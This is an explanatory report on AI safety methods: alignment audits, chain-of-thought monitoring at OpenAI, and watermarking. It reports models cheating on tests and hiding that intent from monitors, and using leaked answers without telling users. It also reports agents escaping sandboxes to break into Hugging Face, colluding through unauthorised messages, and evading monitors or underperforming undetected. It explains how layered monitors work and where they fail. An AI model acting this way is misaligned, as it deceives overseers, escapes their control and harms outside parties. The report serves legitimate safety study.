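Some people still want to reverse-engineer networks completely because understanding all of a model's mechanisms would let researchers check whether it had a hidden goal, even if it behaved perfectly in every test. It would also let them find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. No collection of probes can provide that understanding, because researchers can use a probe or a steering vector to find only what somebody has already named.

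From this point of view, usefulness within a few years is a poor test. Half an explanation of a network may have little practical value, because the hidden goal could be in the other half, but researchers can't reach a full explanation without passing through that stage. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that thinking about impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. It asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that pragmatists compare interpretability, which takes a lot of resources, with methods that take few and never look inside the model. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat those methods on some measure, even if they don't improve anyone's understanding.

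The pragmatists concede part of this. The DeepMind team wrote that the largest discoveries may well come from undirected research, that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do, and that some of the field should continue with it. But the team thought that curiosity already drew more than enough researchers to such work, and that people easily fool themselves without outside checks. Its own year of reducing reconstruction error is a good example. The team also doubted that safety requires a complete explanation. Researchers who want to know whether a model sabotaged a piece of code on purpose need evidence about one event, which is much easier to get than proof that the model would never do so.

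The SAE results support the pragmatists' criticism of the technique more than their criticism of the goal. A set of components that can't capture harmful intent is inadequate, but a better set might exist. The Sonnet 4.5 audit also fits their argument poorly, because it began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team replied that almost anything his group looks at may be interesting, because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, two advantages that most researchers lack.

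### What became of sparse autoencoders

Researchers still develop and use SAEs. Three weeks after the pragmatic statement, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its open models. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study of which components will change a model's behaviour when researchers adjust them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a component from its direction, without example texts. Researchers also use SAEs to study data. One group ran an open model on answers from several chatbots, applied SAEs to its activations, and found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious.

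These are all research uses, and the wider field continues to produce new tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers. The original lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings.

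The researchers who worked on SAEs were also able to move to other methods. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well a simple probe detected harmful intent, and wrote in March 2025 that labs could probably start using such probes immediately for monitoring that takes little compute. János Kramár, who co-wrote that post, later led the study that prepared probes for Gemini.

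## Automated alignment tests before a model's release

For most of the alignment tests that a lab runs before a release, researchers only need to send the model text and read its answers, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders require access to its activations. The tests look for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task. Labs publish the results in system cards, which are reports released with a model that cover its tests, risks and safeguards. Two shared tools for such testing, Inspect and Petri, spread to other organisations within months of publication. But newer models often detect that they are being tested, which has made the results harder to interpret.

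### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Testers lacked shared standards of measurement, and small differences in method can greatly change a result. If a model solves a hacking exercise in 20 percent of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will report a 20 percent success rate. A tester who allows ten attempts, and counts the exercise as solved if any of them works, will report about 89 percent if the attempts are independent.

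Testers build every Inspect test from a dataset of tasks, a solver that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer that grades the answers. They can replace the model and leave everything else unchanged. UK AISI's *Inspect* lists built-in components for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding conversations of several turns and using another model as the grader. Other programmers can add their own. This shared structure lets a second team run the same test, but it doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing.

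According to UK AISI, more than 50 people had contributed code to Inspect by later that year, including staff of frontier labs and other governments' safety institutes. Apollo Research, which tests models for labs, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework. UK AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". One of these was secure sandboxes, isolated computers on which an AI agent can run commands without reaching other systems. A companion collection now offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

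### Petri

Inspect provides the machinery for a test, but somebody still has to write the tasks. Anthropic's Petri hands much of this work to a model. An audit with Petri has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. It might ask whether a model will hide its own mistake from a manager who wants good news.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the target, the model under test, decides to use.
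3. The conversation continues for many turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it against a fixed list of behaviours.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with results from testing 14 leading models on 111 seed instructions. The audits produced cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with harmful requests, and whistleblowing, in which a model leaks information to expose wrongdoing. Because the auditor was trying to provoke these behaviors, the results showed that the models were capable of them, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use. Before releasing Petri, Anthropic had used it on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

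Other organizations soon began using Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January with 70 new scenarios, mentions that UK AISI had adopted the tool for recent research. The institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. A tool that ranks competitors' models is more credible if none of the competitors owns it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now includes over 170 seeds, and UK AISI's red team helps develop it.

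Anthropic kept a larger private audit. Its April 2026 system card lists this "automated behavioral audit" separately from Anthropic's comparisons with other companies' models, which use Petri. Both use an auditor and a judge, but Anthropic has not published the private audit's scenarios.

### The tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes these tests in a release pipeline in detail. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers.

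The private audit consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, gives figures of 2,300 sessions and 1,150 scenarios for the version Anthropic used in April, so the audit had nearly doubled in five months. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it with reduced safety training acted as investigators. Some sessions gave the target real tools on sandboxed computers. Mythos 5 also scored each transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The table shows this audit and some of the other automated tests.

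| Test | What Anthropic did | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Ran about 4,100 simulated sessions | Slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Honesty under pressure | Pressed the model to contradict its own beliefs in 904 prompts | Less honest than other recent Claude models |
| Leaked answers | Left the solution to a coding task among the files | Used it without telling the user 70% of the time |
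| Covert tasks | Told the model to do something harmful on a Linux machine without a monitor noticing | Succeeded in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without |
| Hidden ability | Searched 800 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance | No sign that it had affected the results |
| Influence campaigns | Had a variant with reduced safety training run a campaign on simulated people | Inconclusive |

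The audit also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit restrictions or falsely report that it had finished a task.

A separate check of the training process found a more serious problem. Some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and training rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then wrote a test with new, similar tasks. Every Claude model in production tried to obtain login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious violations in about 20 percent of runs. Engineers had checked the training tasks before using them, but the older models they used for the check were not capable enough to find the loopholes.

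None of these findings stopped the release. Anthropic reviewed all its computer-use training tasks and withdrew about half of them from future training runs until it could improve them. It also added training tasks that discourage such behaviour. These repairs benefit later models but not Mythos 5.1, which had already been through the faulty training.

### Tests that inform and tests that can stop a release

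Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety tests help the company decide whether a model is ready, which safeguards to release with it and what to work on next. The audit of Mythos 5.1 clearly helped the company decide what to work on next. A test can stop a release only if somebody has decided which result would be unacceptable and has the authority to act on it.

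Such a limit would be difficult to set for the audit. The audit's judge scores every transcript on nearly every behaviour, relevant or not, so an average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. The company could require each new model to do no worse than an earlier one, but the result would depend on which one it chose. Mythos 5.1 would have failed against Opus 5 but passed against Mythos 5.

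Tests of dangerous capabilities come closer to being a condition of release, because Anthropic's policy ties them to thresholds. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic therefore released it with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

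Interpreting the influence-campaign test still took a lot of judgement. The variant's score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a lab that can set a result aside after seeing it is not bound by the test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the next model, agreeing that it had not crossed the higher biological threshold but asking what score would have counted as crossing it.

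Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment that summer, from "very low" to "low". It did so because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of a score in the behavioural audit.

### Why testing tools spread so easily

Unlike a detector, a testing tool needs no live traffic and can run on a researcher's computer with ordinary access to a model. If the judge model wrongly flags the target model for lying, someone reads the transcript and discards the result, so the error doesn't affect customers.

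Rare events are also less of a problem, because a researcher can write a thousand scenarios that each give a model a chance to misbehave. Unlike a probe, the tool doesn't need retraining for each new model, since an auditor can send the same opening message to any model that reads text.

Labs disclose little about their detectors, so some may have spread more widely than outsiders can tell. Testers, by contrast, gain from openness because others can repeat their work. The first adopters of Inspect and Petri were specialists who already tested models, so they could judge the tools for themselves and saved their own time by using them.

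### Models that recognise a test

Openness and routine use can make a test less informative by leading the model to behave differently in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this directly by giving two Claude models a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour".

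| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A lab that used only the labelled version would have found Fable 5.2 cheating about a fifth as often as in the unlabelled one. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single honeypot, and its author calls the findings very tentative. The extra line told the model that it was in a test, but it also hinted at what the test was about.

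In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents at OpenAI respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. They compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed its results substantially. A wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

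This could explain why Fable 5.2 responded to a line about "agent behaviour". It also means a lab can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed amount to every score, because a model may look better or worse in a test than it is.

Other experiments changed the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers deleted the passages in which a model recognised a test, and less common when they inserted such passages into other reasoning. Anthropic used a method related to its white-box audit of Sonnet 4.5 to suppress the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on other tests.

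A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In one of the audit's scenarios, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, repeatedly steering the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but a natural language autoencoder described the model's activations as representing an exercise that somebody would score. Such descriptions can be false, so this evidence is only suggestive.

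Anthropic has since published a broader measure based on interpretability tools. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the models' behaviour changed. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether the model would be more or less dangerous in real use.

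Developers are trying to make the tests more realistic. Dish, an addition to Petri, runs the tested model inside the software that surrounds it in a real product, with the same instructions and tools. Meridian Labs explains that this leaves fewer invented details for a model to notice. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The score for how well the audits passed as real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the older audits. But the audits still contain many details that a more capable model could notice.

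### Known tests and perfect scores

Developers can also raise a model's test scores by training on the test, without making the model safer elsewhere. Any company could do this with Petri's seeds, which are public. Anthropic tries to keep its tests separate from its training. None of the alignment tests in the Mythos 5.1 card used the same prompts, tools or detailed scenarios as training, apart from exceptions marked in the card.

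The problem can arise even if no one intends to cheat. Suppose a lab finds that its model guesses passwords, trains it not to, and then tests for password guessing again. The score will probably improve, but the model may still work around other kinds of obstacle. The lab would need a test with different obstacles to find out.

Tests are also less informative when scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. If every new model passes nearly all of a test for a dangerous skill, the test can't rule the danger out or show how much more capable the latest model is. Near-zero rates of bad behaviour are hard to interpret because the test may be too easy. The security company Gray Swan tests whether an automated attacker can plant instructions in material that a coding agent reads. Its older attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.3 percent of attempts. A new attacker, with longer and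 more varied training, succeeded in 19 percent on the same 40 scenarios.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* argues that models were improving faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal tests, and that the company was relying on judgement instead. Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, based on unpublished software flaws. He told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

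### What outside testers can do

Outside testers have caught problems that Anthropic's own tests missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting some real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards for general release were switched off.

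Another outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same on the same test. Anthropic considers this incident minor, but acknowledges in its system card that outsiders, not its internal tests, caught both this and the more serious cybersecurity incidents. The card also lists gaps in the audit, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules.

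Many outside testers have little time to examine a model before its release. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine, according to Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR.

METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, to assess how well the model could do AI research. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The conclusions therefore depend on what the company chose to measure and share, though that does not make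 them wrong.

The next assessment had similar limits. METR (2026) published its observations on Mythos 5.2 in November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early version of the model. METR referred readers to a separate report on AI research at Anthropic, for which it had seen much more internal information. Outside testers can therefore get better access when a lab agrees to it, and the evaluators Anthropic has since brought into the company may see even more.

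More testing time just before a release would not prevent harm that a model does earlier. While OpenAI was testing the safety of its models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. Anthropic's April 2026 system card includes an alignment assessment that the company carried out before its own staff could use the model widely. This moves one check earlier, but the company still does the check itself.

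## Monitoring the reasoning of internal agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write code, sometimes with unreleased models. Tests before a release can't show what these agents do in the meantime. OpenAI therefore uses another model as a monitor, which reads the agents' work, including their chains of thought. The method appeared in a research paper in March 2025 and was in routine use on internal coding about seven months later. In July 2026, agents in a part of the company that the monitor didn't cover broke into the systems of the model host Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended the monitor to much more of its work, but its newer models reveal less in their reasoning.

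### Catching a model that cheats on its tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) examines an OpenAI reasoning model during its training on programming tasks. The model earned a reward if its code passed a set of tests. It learned to cheat, for instance by making the program stop before the tests ran, which the grading software counted as a success. Its chain of thought often mentioned the cheating explicitly, with remarks such as "Let's hack".

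The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to read records of the training and pick out the cheating. It caught 60 percent of the cases when it saw only the agent's actions and 95 percent when it could also read the chain of thought. A line of code that skips a test may be a cheat or an ordinary step in debugging, and the reasoning often shows which. Recognising a stated plan to cheat also takes less skill than writing the code, so a lab doesn't need a monitor more capable than its best agent.

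The 95 percent figure applies to two blatant kinds of cheating that the researchers already knew about. The model also had no reason to hide its intentions. In a further experiment, the researchers gave it a reason by reducing the reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in the reasoning. The model cheated less and solved more tasks properly after a little of this training. With more training, it stopped writing about cheating but still cheated often, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

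### Why OpenAI can't train agents to pass the check

Engineers normally improve a product by testing it, changing whatever failed and testing again until it passes. At Facebook, a developer who fixed the bug behind one of Infer's warnings removed both the bug and the warning. This doesn't work with a chain-of-thought monitor, because training can remove the warning and leave the fault in place. Suppose a lab uses this reward:

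reward = test result − λ × suspicion

The test result is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The monitor's suspicion runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. On a hard task that the model can solve honestly 30 percent of the time, with λ set to 1, the average rewards might be:

| What the model does | Tests pass | Suspicion | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 30% of the time | 0 | 0.3 |
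| Cheats and writes about it | Always | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | Always | 0 | 1 |

Training favours the last row. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it lowers only the reward for cheating openly.

Baker and colleagues therefore advised labs not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if their models behave somewhat worse without it. They called this loss in performance a "monitorability tax". A lab can still use what the monitor finds to repair a test that allowed cheating, rewrite a task or decide not to deploy a model. But these responses take longer than adding a penalty to training. And if a lab repeatedly discards the models that its monitor flags and keeps the rest, it still selects for models that avoid being flagged, though far more weakly than training does.

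### The monitor of internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring more than 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It received everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought and tool use. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. The March version could only report actions after an agent had taken them, though SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that a faster monitor might eventually check them beforehand.

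The system had by then run for five months and examined tens of millions of coding sessions. None had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 had triggered moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's own red-teaming. This was at most about one session in 10,000, or roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read.

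Most of the misbehaviour came from agents that were too eager to finish a task. They tried to get around restrictions, and some attempted to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sign of goals beyond the task, such as self-preservation. In one case, the transcript clearly showed what the agent had done, but readers disagreed about why. After an automated process asked it for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to answer with commands, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to stop the questions.

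Other readers asked whether a model would report another copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion, and said it checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models. OpenAI had also reported that the monitor flagged every case employees had noticed. This is a fairly easy standard to meet, since employees are unlikely to notice an agent that conceals what it is doing. The researcher answered that current models seemed unable to control their reasoning, so a monitor would probably detect any plans to evade it. That assumption was reasonable in March but became less reliable within six months.

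Reading the whole session turned out to be important for long-running agents. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that had worked around a security scanner during internal use and had said so in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to judge what a whole sequence of actions was leading to. It also turned such incidents into tests. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but warned that this approach works only if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. He wrote that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest symptom.

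### The Hugging Face incident

That summer OpenAI was also measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such work because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents escaped the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for material that would help with their tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

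The chain-of-thought monitor was not running on these evaluations. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it had focused this monitoring on internal coding and paid less attention to research workloads, which include training and evaluation. It estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been by about 10 July, nine days before OpenAI detected the activity it then linked to the break-in.

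OpenAI could have gotten that warning with tools it already had. Its researchers had published the method 16 months earlier, and its monitor had been reading the work of coding agents for about nine months. The company had a good reason to switch off the blocking classifiers, but a monitor that only reads and reports would not have changed the test results. The 99.9 percent coverage figure applied only to coding traffic, which did not include these agents.

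OpenAI made its estimate already knowing what the agents had done, and for a system it had improved since July. There is still some independent reason to believe the estimate, because the chains of thought contained evidence that a monitor could have found. When OpenAI later searched those from one of the training runs behind the main model involved, it found agents sending each other unauthorised messages. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply as training went on.

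An earlier warning might not have been enough, however. On 27 June an ordinary security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in one of these evaluations, but they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline but resumed the evaluations two days later. In May, one team had seen agents leaving messages for each other, but the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood how important this was.

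*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside reviewers who tested the monitoring for three weeks that summer also found gaps.

OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It wants staff to hear of worrying activity within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. In June, staff needed a reason to stop an evaluation. OpenAI now expects the people it pages to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

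OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by early September the company was monitoring all internal use of its new Astra models that involved tools. It had paused workloads that lacked the required safeguards until they met the standard. It also added a similar monitor to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

### Four automated layers

A powerful model can't cheaply read everything that every agent does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers, followed by a human response:

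- layer 0 consists of activation probes, which cost very little to run;
- layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's work;
- layer 2 is an agent that investigates;
- layer 3 is a further automated investigation.

An investigating agent could look for facts missing from the transcript, such as whether someone had authorized an unusual action. Network analysts need the same kind of information to dismiss benign triggers.

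A simple calculation shows why a lab would want several layers of monitoring. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day, of which 100 involve serious misbehaviour. Each layer checks only the sessions that the previous one passed on, and it passes on 95 percent of the serious cases and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The first layer would pass on 95 serious cases and about 50,000 harmless ones, and the second would reduce these to about 90 and 2,500.

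| After | Harmless sessions left | Serious sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 49,995 | 95 |
| Layer 1 | 2,500 | 90 |
| Layer 2 | 125 | 86 |
| Layer 3 | 6 | 81 |

With all four layers, people would receive about 87 cases, nearly all of them real, compared with more than 50,000 from layer 0 alone. But the four layers would miss 19 serious cases, compared with five for layer 0 alone. A later layer can't recover a case that an earlier one has dropped, so the first needs a low threshold even if it passes on a lot of harmless work. As with layered misuse filters, more false alarms will get through if the layers tend to make the same mistakes.

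OpenAI evaluates the system by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic but few, and engineers may have adjusted the monitors to catch them. Simulated attacks can fill some gaps, but they cover only what somebody thought to simulate.

An audit of traffic can find cases that nobody thought of, including ones that every layer missed. But serious cases are rare. If they make up one session in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Auditors therefore have to read a very large sample or choose sessions that look more suspicious than average, and the second method may miss cases in which an agent hid its actions well.

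### Astra's less revealing reasoning

In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less likely to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

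OpenAI measures a model's control over its reasoning by checking how often it follows instructions about how to write that reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't hide anything in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, quotes the results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent.

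OpenAI also compared three kinds of monitor. One read only the reasoning, another read only the actions and their results, and the third, which OpenAI uses in production, read everything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Much of the drop occurred because Astra needs fewer words of reasoning to do the same work, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The monitor that read only actions and their results did better with Astra than with earlier models.

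When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it could also deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in text about something else. When a task required written reasoning, the monitor that read everything always detected it.

UK AISI tested how much Astra could do without writing any reasoning. Mowshowitz says it could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, while he would have expected five to nine minutes based on its general ability. The size of the jump is uncertain because UK AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and because UK AISI had little time and couldn't complete its tests of agents.

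OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model behaving well and treats monitoring as an additional layer. The evasion occurred mostly in tests where the model was instructed to evade, and overall Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to training pressure on the chain of thought or changes to the model's architecture.

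Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI uses the monitor to show that the model is well behaved, and the model's good behaviour to show that a weaker monitor is acceptable. The simulation illustrates the problem. If a monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 45 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. The real difference in detection is probably smaller, because the production monitor also reads actions, but the number of flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaves less or is caught less often.

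He also doubts that intelligence explains the whole decline. It was larger than the trend across earlier models would suggest, and it was greatest in areas where a model might have something to hide, such as destructive actions. OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, reduced a model's control over its reasoning, but Astra's control increased during training. Astra's training data may also contain many descriptions of how labs monitor models. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, which passes data through some of the network's layers repeatedly so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Astra uses it only a little, and OpenAI believes the effect on monitoring is minimal.

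OpenAI was somewhat reassured that Astra could not hide complex reasoning, since this seemed to limit evasion to misbehaviour that requires little thought. Mowshowitz argues that this limit is weaker than it sounds, because a model could write out useful calculations without stating their purpose. Similarly, someone planning a revolution could keep train times in a notebook that the secret police read, as long as the notebook never mentioned the revolution.

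Rob Wiblin was harsher, accusing OpenAI of "burning down the only meaningful bit of safety assurance" available today. Mowshowitz thinks some of the reaction went too far, because monitors that read actions still catch most of the tested sabotage. He worries that other labs will stop protecting readable reasoning if they believe OpenAI already has. But if greater capability alone caused the decline, he doubts that chain-of-thought monitoring will survive another year without active improvement.

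In the system card, OpenAI accepts part of this argument. If monitorability keeps falling at this rate, the company expects soon to be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in control in future training runs. It is also looking for ways to monitor activations, and for training methods that encourage models to write revealing reasoning without teaching them to hide things. Mowshowitz complained in September that OpenAI had no promising backup and didn't look inside its models at all. The probes OpenAI described eight weeks later are a start because, like Anthropic's activation-based monitors, they don't depend on what the model writes.

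## Text watermarking at Google and OpenAI

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise the text later. Google put one into its Gemini chatbot in 2024. OpenAI had a working watermark by about mid-2023 but did not mark ChatGPT's text until autumn 2026, and then only in the European Union, where the law had begun to require it. The companies' methods were closely related, so technical readiness explains little of the difference.

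Software can also look for AI-written text without relying on a watermark, by learning what such text tends to look like. OpenAI released such a classifier in January 2023. Digital Trends reports that it recognised only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI soon withdrew it.

### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. The watermark changes this draw. In Google's method, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to compute a 0 or a 1 for each candidate. These values look random to anyone without the key. The draw then favours candidates with a 1.

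Suppose the next word could be "big" or "large", each with a probability of 50 percent, and each word has a value of 0 or 1. The software draws twice and, if the two drawn words have different values, keeps the one with a 1. If only "big" has a 1, the model writes "big" unless both draws are "large", so "big" appears 75 percent of the time. When different words come before, "large" will have the 1, so neither word becomes more common overall. Averaged over the four equally likely ways to assign the values, the chosen word has a 1 in 62.5 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent in text written without the key.

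The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recomputes the values and counts the 1s. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives the standard test statistic for G favoured tokens in a text of T tokens, where γ is the share expected by chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. The table applies the formula to the example, where γ is 0.5 and 62.5 percent of the tokens have a 1.

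| Tokens | 1s expected by chance | 1s found | z | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 23% |
| 64 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 3% |
| 256 | 128 | 160 | 4 | 0.004% |

The pattern is equally strong in all three texts, but a single sentence provides too little evidence. When a text is four times as long, the surplus quadruples, while the typical deviation due to chance only doubles. A strict threshold of 4 would keep false alarms very rare, but the detector would miss about half of marked 256-token texts and nearly all shorter ones.

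Predictable text causes a similar problem. If the model gives one word a 99 percent probability at every step, both draws nearly always produce the same word, so the key rarely affects the choice. The share of 1s is then only 50.5 percent, and the detector would need more than 160,000 tokens to reach a z of 4. This makes computer code and short factual answers hard to mark.

### Google's test on 20 million responses

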